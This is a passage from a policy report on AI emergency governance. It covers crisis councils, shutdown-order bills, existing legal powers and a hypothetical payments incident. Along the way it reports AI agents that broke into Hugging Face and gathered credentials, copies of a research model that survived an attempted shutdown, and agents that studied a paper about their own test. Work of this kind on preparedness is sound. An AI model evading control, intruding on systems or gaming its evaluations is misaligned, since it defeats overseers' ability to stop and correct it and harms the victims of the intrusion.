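| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | The Treasury secretary or a majority of members | At least quarterly, and at short notice in a crisis | Whether to place a large non-bank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision |
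| National Coordination Mechanism (Australia) | The National Emergency Management Agency | Same day in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage | Nothing binding; governments and companies share information and match needs to resources |
| Emergency response system (China) | Local government first, then higher levels as severity rises | Set by four grades of severity | Binding orders to companies and the public |

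COBR usually relies on a lead agency, the public body that directs the response to a given kind of emergency. In Britain this is normally the department closest to the problem. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single lead departments when it prepares for emergencies that affect the whole country. A single department could also struggle to lead the response to a runaway AI incident, because the officials who understand the model would work in one department and those who understand payments in another.

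The American cyber group is based on a 2016 presidential directive that divides the work among three leads. The FBI pursues the attacker, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. In December 2020, the agencies announced a coordination group within three days of the security company FireEye disclosing the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which had gone unnoticed for months. That was quick, but in the payments case, a shutdown after just one day would prevent only a tenth of the loss.

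The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a firm under Federal Reserve supervision only by a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary. In the banking crisis of March 2023, however, the main decision was made outside the council. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, and by Sunday evening the government had guaranteed all its deposits. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation recommended the guarantee, and the Treasury secretary approved it after consulting the president. They could act over a weekend largely because a statute already specified whose agreement they needed.

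Australia's mechanism brings companies in quickly. When a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world on July 19, 2024, officials and affected businesses met the same day. China's system gives officials the most power, and its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security among the risks. But the system organizes the response around where an emergency happens, and a model running on rented servers in several provinces has no obvious location.

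### Who belongs on an AI council

The members of a standing council know one another and have practised together, but they may have little to do for years. An ad hoc group can include exactly the right specialists, but spends its first hours finding them. A small permanent staff with a list of experts on call would avoid much of that delay. The staff would also need a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the affected systems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face collected credentials for the company's internal messaging.

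Security clearance requirements can exclude the people a council most needs. Intelligence about foreign networks may be secret, few academic or company engineers have clearance, and vetting can take months. A government can vet a list of experts in advance, keep most of the meeting unclassified, and have a smaller group handle the secret material.

The hardest choice is how far to involve the developer. Its engineers know the model best, but the company also has the most to lose from a shutdown or an admission. OpenAI's on-call staff concluded in June that the agents' run could continue, and nobody outside the company could question them. A council could question the engineers and then have them leave before members discuss what to do. It should also hear from the victims and from the companies that rent out the servers. In July, Hugging Face's investigators had evidence pointing to OpenAI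 before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

Engineers from rival laboratories could check the developer's claims, but their employers might profit from a competitor's shutdown, so these engineers should also leave before the council decides.

### When the experts disagree

A council's decision can depend on how it combines its experts' views. On the earlier figures for the payments case, closing the affected computing centres is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real exceeds about 13%. Suppose five experts put that chance at 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 60%, and each favours closure if their estimate is above 13%.

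| Decision rule | Result |
|---|---|
| All five must favour closure | Stay open, because two are against |
| Two-thirds must favour closure | Stay open, because three out of five is only 60% |
| A simple majority must favour closure | Close, by three votes to two |
| Vote on whether the threat is "probably real" | Stay open, by four votes to one |
| Average the estimates and compare with 13% | Close, because the average is 24% |

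Voting on whether the threat is "probably real" is the worst of these rules because it raises the threshold from 13% to 50%. Unanimity gives the least worried expert a veto. Averaging uses all the estimates but treats the experts as equally well informed. If only the expert who answered 60% has read the logs, the others need to hear that expert's reasons before anyone averages the estimates.

A better procedure is for the experts to write down their estimates separately, discuss the differences and then estimate again. One named official would make the decision and record any dissent. The official needs a deputy who can make the decision if the official doesn't answer a call within, say, half an hour.

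### What governments would have to prepare

Researchers called for a dedicated emergency body two years before the Hugging Face breach. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents scenarios for three threats to the United States: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor that steals a model's weights, and users who bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it examines how the federal government would detect and respond to the threat, and where it would fall short. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact.

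Wasil and colleagues recommended a permanent emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. They also wanted a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular drills and a clearer division of responsibilities between agencies. Scenarios like theirs can show that a role is missing, but they provide little evidence of how likely each emergency is.

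A year later, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, found many of the same gaps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reported that governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It warned that firewalls and malware detection may not contain an advanced system, especially one that has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. Among other measures, it recommended that developers write escalation procedures in advance and practise them regularly.

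A government can't afford every possible preparation, so it needs some way to choose. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, piloted a method that doesn't require anyone to predict which emergency will happen:

1. They divided emergencies into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber threats.
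2. Within each class they picked three two-way distinctions, such as whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations.
3. They listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as containing a deployed model.
4. For each scenario, they asked whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
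5. They ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each passed a given test. The "no-regret" test, for example, selects measures that help at least partly and have no severe side effects.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top on every test but one, which counted only measures powerful enough to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model, the highest share. A council would therefore help in most emergencies but would seldom end one unless somebody could also contain the model.

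Loss-of-control scenarios were also the hardest to improvise for. Mengesha and colleagues put the gap between what these scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise at 62%, compared with 36% for cyber threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 would work is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

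The pilot's numbers are weak evidence. The team did its own rating and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each. It also counted a capability as necessary if other essential measures depend on it, which makes more capabilities look indispensable. The team attaches little weight to the exact ranking. It mainly advises choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. Both steps take little enough effort to be worthwhile even if the ranking is wrong.

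Companies' plans have a similar gap. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) points out that developers' safety policies set internal triggers for stronger safeguards but assume that prevention will work. Other companies and officials can't see how a developer would respond if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry", in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans to find conflicts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act as promised.

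Such a comparison could be useful in the payments case. The developer might expect its cloud provider to isolate suspect servers within an hour, while the provider plans to wait for a government order. Without a registry, the two companies would discover the conflict during the emergency.

Mengesha doubts that companies will prepare enough on their own, because each company pays for its own preparation while everyone benefits from it. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators. The registry could keep the plans themselves confidential, which would also stop a future AI system from studying them, as OpenAI's agents studied the published paper on their test.

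### What exists in Washington

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, in a social media post that Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff. The name follows a September 29 executive order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

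The Force's authority comes from the president's power to organise the executive branch. No act of Congress gives it powers over companies, so it cannot fine a developer, demand its documents or stop a model on its own authority. It can press agencies to use the powers they have, and its task includes finding ways to improve the federal response under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). None of its four leaders comes from Commerce or Homeland Security, which would gain emergency powers under the two main House bills of July, or from the Treasury, which would matter most in a payments failure.

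So far the Force has worked more like a policy review than an emergency council. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on February 12, 2027. The Force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers.

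The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is in charge of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On November 12 he described progress on national reporting standards, and the group discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* calls the Force "a group of advisers". IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had announced no mandatory reporting requirements by mid-November.

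The attorney general set up a separate Justice Department task force in October. It sorts out overlapping investigations and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. That gives Clayton's group direct contact with the FBI and federal prosecutors. But the developer's engineers may say less if prosecutors join the emergency calls.

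AI chief executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Their companies' promises cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty to attend a meeting or obey a council, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord.

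Congress has a smaller effort, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which three House members launched on November 19. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "a rapid-response body". After a significant incident, the caucus would bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff, and would look for possible legislation, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

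The House AI safety caucus would have almost no part in the response to an emergency, because a caucus is an informal association of members that can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor and has no authority over agencies or companies. It could help Congress agree on a law afterward. Its members include the lead sponsors of both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

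### The payments case: the first 72 hours

Suppose the developer in the payments case is American, the United States is one of the three affected countries, and officials can use only the arrangements in place in late 2026. The times below are invented, like the rest of the case.

- **Hour 0 to 1: nobody has the job of taking the call.** An engineer at the company sees the model connecting to outside servers. She could try the FBI, CISA or a contact at the White House, but no law tells her which. In Australia, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited a day and a half in a public inbox.
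- **Hours 1 to 6: nobody connects the reports.** Payment systems fail, and banks call their regulators and the Treasury. Those officials suspect a faulty update or a criminal attack, while the FBI has a report about a misbehaving model. OpenAI needed nine days to make the same kind of connection after the Hugging Face breach.
- **Hours 6 to 12: nobody leads on the model.** CISA and the Treasury ask for a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The 2016 directive puts the FBI in charge of pursuing the attacker, but here the attacker is a program, and its operator is on the phone offering to help. Clayton, Commerce and Homeland Security all have a plausible claim to lead.
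- **Hours 12 to 24: nobody has chosen the experts.** The group needs people who can search outside machines for copies of the model. Several of the best candidates lack clearances, and officials argue over whether the developer's engineers may stay for the discussion.
- **Hours 24 to 48: nobody knows who decides.** The experts now put the chance that the threat is real at 60%, and the group asks whether to close the affected computing centres. Whether anyone can legally order this is a separate problem. On the earlier figures, the closure would by now cost more than it could be expected to save.
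- **Hours 48 to 72: nobody gives the all-clear.** Banks want to reconnect, but the technical team can't rule out remaining copies. Each of the three governments decides for itself. If one reconnects too early, a surviving copy could reach the other two again.

Delays in the first 24 hours do the most damage. If the chance that the threat is real stays at 20%, closing the centres is worthwhile only while it would still prevent at least a third of the $30 billion loss. If that share falls steadily from a half to a tenth over the first day, it drops below a third after ten hours, when the agencies in the sequence above are still settling who leads.

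With a staffed telephone line, a lead agency and a list of vetted experts, the question could plausibly have reached an official by hour 6 or 8. These would help less in the last two days, because the search for copies depends on technical work that a council can't speed up much. But the council can agree beforehand on who gives the all-clear and what evidence that person needs, and get the other governments to accept the same test.

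## Power to order an AI system stopped

On the second day of the payments case, officials ask whether anyone can legally order a shutdown. They need an emergency order, which is a binding, time-limited government instruction to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of an AI system. No American statute yet authorizes such orders against AI developers. Several proposals would authorize them, and governments could stretch some older powers to similar effect.

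A licence condition, unlike an emergency order, applies before anything has gone wrong. A nuclear operator needs permission to run a reactor and can lose it by breaking the terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules of this kind for AI on November 30, 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and government authority to block unsafe models. A licence requires the company to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous.

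A product recall makes a seller retrieve or repair goods that customers already have. Carmakers can do this because they know roughly who owns their cars. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers without recalling anything, but it can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

In a voluntary pause, the company decides when to stop and when to start again. Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI decided on its own to restart its cyber evaluations shortly before the Hugging Face breach.

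### How an order would work under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the most detailed version of the power. It belongs to the Secretary of Commerce and requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Besides meeting the bill's threshold for casualties or property damage, the danger must take one of three forms:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
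- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that ruined thousands of investors with bad but honest advice would not qualify, however large the losses.

An order need not stop the whole model. The Secretary could restrict its use by certain people, for certain purposes or through certain channels, or let it run only with specified safeguards. The procedure has five stages:

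1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, with or without a technical assessment. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the company receives it.
2. **Hearing.** The company has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the application to hold it and decide. A hearing officer whom the Secretary picks may preside. The government has to share the information it relied on and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence supports the order".
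3. **Final order.** The Secretary can replace a provisional order that is still in force with a final one lasting 90 days. This takes a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published relevant assessment methods, the finding must apply them.
4. **Renewal.** The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill puts no limit on the number of renewals.
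5. **Rescission.** Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once they are met or the risk has passed. If the company asks for this, the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. If a company applies for a hearing on day 1 and the decision comes on day 31, the order stops binding the company on day 38 unless the Secretary has issued a final order. If the company waits until day 10 to apply, the decision could come on day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue a second provisional order only if the facts are materially different.

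Until there is a final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. After that, the federal district court in Washington would have exclusive jurisdiction and could set an order aside if it was unlawful or arbitrary. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the company's non-constitutional objections might never reach a judge. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days, but the Secretary would not have to publish an order unless it was final.

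Anyone who violates an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The company in the payments case has $8 billion in cash and liquid assets, enough to pay that for 800 days. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for willful violations.

### The clause that binds other officials

The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes section 8 as the only way any federal actor, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any such action taken outside the section would be unenforceable, and a company could sue to block it. One advantage is that a developer would not receive contradictory orders from different departments at once.

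Oddly, the clause would also give officials more freedom to act on small risks than on large ones. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, they could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models on the ground that a catastrophe was imminent, but they could still have done so by citing a lesser danger or a different reason.

The clause also overrides any law that does not expressly refer to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If Congress passed both bills as written, the Secretary of Homeland Security might be unable to use the new shutdown power in the worst emergencies.

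*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill's emergency threshold is much higher than its reporting triggers. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met the reporting triggers at first but not the emergency threshold. Even with a report by June 30, the Secretary would have had to argue that agents leaving notes in a package store posed a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar loss. By July 12, agents had administrative access at a company that many other firms rely on, so the argument would have been much easier to make, but nobody yet knew whose agents they were.

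### Competing proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide whether to order an AI system stopped. The Secretary would act through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

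The bill handles what happens after an order better than section 8 does. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, by on-site inspection if necessary. Requiring preservation would help investigators, who otherwise depend on the company to think of saving this evidence during a crisis.

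The bill is weaker on time limits, because the order itself has no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and the bill contains no criminal penalty.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement does not name the official who would decide.

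Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

| Proposal | Who decides | Threshold | Internal use | Status on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
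| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Covered | In House committee; revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Covered only if the company also sells the system | In House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Not named in the announcement | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not addressed in the announcement | Outline only |
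| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape | Covers "release or use" of a model | Private draft |

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico. None of these changes concerns emergency orders. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to them, and she may go ahead without him.

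All unfinished House bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin sees some signs of a supermajority for kill switches, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls on China.

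California could adopt a shutdown power first. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from a website for risk managers, reports that recommendations the state released in November would also allow emergency shutdowns. The FRONTIER Act would probably not block such a power, because its ban on new state duties covers transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its exclusivity clause binds only federal officials.

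### What governments can do without new law

The most obvious American laws are poorly suited to stopping an AI system. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad. A model that escapes from a company in California does not obviously meet that test. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will not interpret it broadly.

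The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. The president could try to use the allocation power to direct computing capacity away from a dangerous model. But Congress wrote the law to get things made, and a court might well reject its use as a shutdown power.

Export controls can work quickly, as Anthropic found in June. They cover transfers of technology abroad and to foreign nationals inside the United States, so a developer that can't tell foreign users from American ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone. But the controls give officials no clear power to stop an American company from running the model itself with American staff, and officials would need that power in the payments case.

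The Trump administration's framework for new models follows Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't create new legal duties for private companies without a statute's support. If a developer refused to withdraw a model, the government could withhold contracts or use export controls, but it would need some other law to compel a shutdown.

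The European Commission has more explicit authority. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure suits a dispute lasting weeks, since the Commission will usually want to evaluate the model and talk to the provider first. These powers also apply only to models on the EU market, and the model in the payments case is unreleased.

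Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader. Its definition of an emergency includes serious harm caused by disruption to the supply of money, which describes the payments failure almost exactly. If existing law is inadequate and the need is urgent, ministers can make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. Parliament has to approve these within seven days, and they lapse after 30. Ministers could use them to ban the model in Britain or close a British data centre, but the regulations would not apply to the developer's servers in America. No government has used this part of the act, even during the Covid pandemic.

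The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would give British ministers a narrower power to direct regulated businesses, including data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT, to act against a threat to national security. The bill would not regulate AI developers as such.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 already gives the government a similar power. When an incident seriously threatens the country and the owner of the affected infrastructure is unwilling or unable to deal with it, the home affairs minister can direct the owner to act. In a cyber incident the minister can, as a last resort and with the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister, have the Australian Signals Directorate intervene in the system. The act covers payment systems, hospitals and data storage. Because it applies to the infrastructure, officials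 could act without knowing who built the AI model.

### The Energy Secretary's grid orders

The closest existing parallel to an AI emergency order is the US Energy Secretary's power over the electricity grid. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Secretary declare an emergency and require private companies to generate or transmit electricity, without notice or a hearing if necessary. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

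The Department of Energy can issue an emergency order within hours. On December 24, 2022, during a severe winter storm, PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, asked for one and received it the same day. PJM monitors the grid constantly and could tell the department what PJM needed. The AI industry has no independent operator that does this, so the Secretary of Commerce would have to rely on the developer, its outside assessors or the victims for information.

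The grid orders also show how an emergency measure can outlast the event that seemed to justify it. In May 2025, the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its planned closure, though neither the plant's owner nor the regional grid operator had asked for this. The department renewed the order repeatedly. By the end of September, the owner put the net cost at about $80 million, to be recovered from electricity customers. Michigan's attorney general argued that no emergency existed and challenged the order in court. A final order under the FRONTIER Act could also be renewed every 90 days, but the Secretary would have to justify each renewal with new findings.

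Congress dealt with cyberattacks on the grid separately in 2015. The president must declare a grid security emergency in writing before the Energy Secretary can issue orders, which can last up to 15 days. Requiring two officials makes misuse harder, but the secretary can't act until someone reaches the president. No president had made such a declaration by 2025, so it's hard to say how long the extra step would take.

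Section 202(c) orders mostly keep equipment running, so a mistaken one wastes money or adds pollution, while a mistaken order to stop an AI system takes a service away from people who may depend on it. The grid law also provides for compensation between the companies involved and protects companies that break environmental rules to obey an order. Neither House bill has a rule on who pays if an order proves unnecessary.

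### A model running only inside its developer

The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so the Secretary could suspend the model in the payments case. The Secretary could also have suspended OpenAI's research model if the risk had met the threshold.

The government would still have to learn what was happening inside the company. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The very largest, with over $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending in three years, would also have outside assessors with access to their systems. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have up to 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. That might be fast enough if a model's behaviour worsened over several weeks, but it is far too slow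 for the payments case.

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that private assessors can never substitute for the government's own authority to act. Section 8 is consistent with this because the Secretary doesn't need a referral. But the section doesn't authorize anyone to enter a company's premises and check that it has obeyed. A company can also be wrong in good faith about whether it has stopped a system, as OpenAI was when its staff believed they had shut down every version of the research model. Congress could provide for such checks by combining the FRONTIER Act's coverage of internal models with the inspections in the AI Kill Switch Act.

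### Public weights and escaped copies

An emergency order can bind only people and organisations. Under section 8, these are the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. The order would cover modified versions of the model by default, and also later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

The Secretary could order the developer to stop distributing copies of a model's weights, but a stranger who downloaded them last year is not acting in concert with the developer and could lawfully keep using them. A website that kept hosting the weights after learning of the order might arguably be bound too, which would slow their spread. Officials therefore have far more influence over a model before its weights are released than afterwards.

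A larger gap concerns escaped copies, because neither House bill would authorise officials to close the affected computing centres in the payments case. Section 8 would bind a cloud provider that kept running the model for the developer after learning of the order, but not a bank with a hidden copy on one of its servers. The AI Kill Switch Act allows orders only to the company responsible for the system. Officials could ask the centres' owners to close voluntarily. Many might agree if payment systems were failing, but others would want to know who would compensate them.

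Investigators might be able to get a criminal warrant to delete copies of a runaway model from some of these machines. In 2021, a court allowed the FBI to delete malicious code from hundreds of privately owned American servers without first asking the owners. To get a similar warrant, investigators would have to persuade a judge that somebody had probably committed a crime, which is harder when no person intended the intrusion. The president also has an old power to close wire communication facilities, but only during a war or the threat of one. The British and Australian powers fit this situation better because they can apply to whoever controls the machines.

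### A system on which hospitals depend

Suppose the payments model had also been sold to hospitals, which used it to check prescriptions and schedule operations. A full shutdown might then injure patients whom the runaway copies had not harmed.

Section 8 would let the Secretary exempt the hospitals. Whether that is wise depends on the probability, p, that the threat is real. Say that a full shutdown would cost $2 billion in lost business, plus harm to patients that officials value at $1 billion, and would prevent half of the $30 billion loss. With an exemption for hospitals, the $1 billion disappears from the cost, but the order prevents only 45% of the loss. The exemption therefore gives up an expected saving of

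p × 0.05 × $30 billion = p × $1.5 billion.

That is less than the $1 billion it avoids if p is below about 67%. Officials acting on early and uncertain evidence should therefore usually exempt the hospitals, and reconsider if the evidence gets much stronger. All these figures are invented, and the value placed on harm to patients would be the most disputed.

As drafted, section 8 makes the exemption easy to forget. An order applies to modified versions of a model unless it provides otherwise, and medical software companies often adapt general models for their own products. A Secretary who signs a short, broad order could therefore shut down a prescription checker without knowing it existed. The section does not require anyone to warn users, and the Secretary need not publish a provisional order, so a hospital might first learn of the order when its software stopped responding.

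The AI Kill Switch Act does more for hospitals. It would require companies to notify users, and it would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules. Those rules could provide for moving a dependent service to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. This only works if the hospital has a backup and has practised using it. Both bills are designed for a company that refuses to stop. A frightened developer might instead withdraw its model from everyone within minutes, and neither bill would let an official order it to keep a restricted version running for hospitals.

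### Who should sign the order

The main argument for a single named decision-maker is speed, since the agencies in the payments case lose hours settling who leads. A single official also can't blame a committee afterwards. Lieu made a related argument for his bill, saying the government needs "clear authority and process" (quoted in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Section 8 goes further by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consult the department's new Under Secretary for AI Security, but not to get that official's agreement.

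One person can also be wrong, unreachable or under pressure. Anthropic's draft would reduce these risks by giving the decision to a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but government lawyers would first have to assemble evidence. On the earlier figures for the payments case, each hour of delay on the first day means another $500 million of losses can no longer be prevented. If there is a 20% chance that the threat is real, the expected cost of waiting is $100 million an hour. A judge might be a good choice for a danger that builds up over weeks, but in the payments case six hours in court would have an expected cost of $600 million.

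The choice of Commerce is harder to defend. The department promotes trade and American business and has little experience managing emergencies. Its independence is also in question. According to Lau and colleagues, House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about a chip buyer suspected of smuggling. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

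Supporters of Commerce can argue that it knows more about frontier models than most of the government. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them, and its export control officials have already restricted access to two. The new Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and license the outside assessors, and so would know the companies before any emergency. These points answer the charge of technical ignorance well, but they don't show that anyone at Commerce would answer an emergency call overnight or know which hospitals and banks a shutdown would harm.

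The alternatives also have gaps. Homeland Security has CISA, which helps victims of cyberattacks every day, but the department has less experience evaluating models. The Energy Department has national laboratories and issues the grid orders. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would have the department test frontier models for loss of control and other dangers. But the Energy Department has no regular relationship with the companies that run payment systems or hospital software.

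Congress could leave the decision with Commerce and have CISA's operations staff take the calls, find out who depends on the model and prepare the order for signature. The Secretary would also need a deputy with legal authority to sign, which section 8 does not expressly provide. The two agencies could practise the sequence once a year with a developer and a few hospitals, and measure how long it takes to get a signed order to the company.

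## Keeping emergency powers accountable

Whichever official gets the power to stop an AI system, somebody else has to make sure that the official uses it properly and gives it up in time. The problem can be set out in four steps:

1. Emergencies need speed.
2. Speed requires discretion, because nobody can write rules in advance for every case.
3. Officials can abuse discretion, or keep it after the emergency has passed.
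4. An emergency power therefore needs limits that still work under pressure.

The first step holds in the opening hours, when each hour of delay in the payments case has an expected cost of $100 million. It is much less true of renewals, because a week of hearings adds no danger to the public if the existing order stays in force while Congress or a court considers extending it.

Scholars disagree about whether governments should follow rules in a crisis. Stephen Holmes, a law professor, concluded that they should after watching two nurses prepare his injured daughter for a blood transfusion. The nurses read the blood type aloud from the bag and the chart, then swapped and read it again. The routine took time, but it prevented a common and deadly mistake. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, replies that rules suit events that recur, and that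 the government had no useful protocol to follow after the September 11 attacks because nothing like them had happened before.

Both arguments apply to AI incidents. Officials can use a checklist for steps that every incident will need, such as preserving logs or confirming that an order names the right model, but not for deciding whether to close a particular data centre.

History supports the third step. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933 over the banking crisis, according to Becky Little, a writer for the History Channel. The fourth step follows from the others, but legal scholars disagree about which limits work, and some doubt that courts or legislatures can impose any during the crisis.

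### Three theories of emergency power

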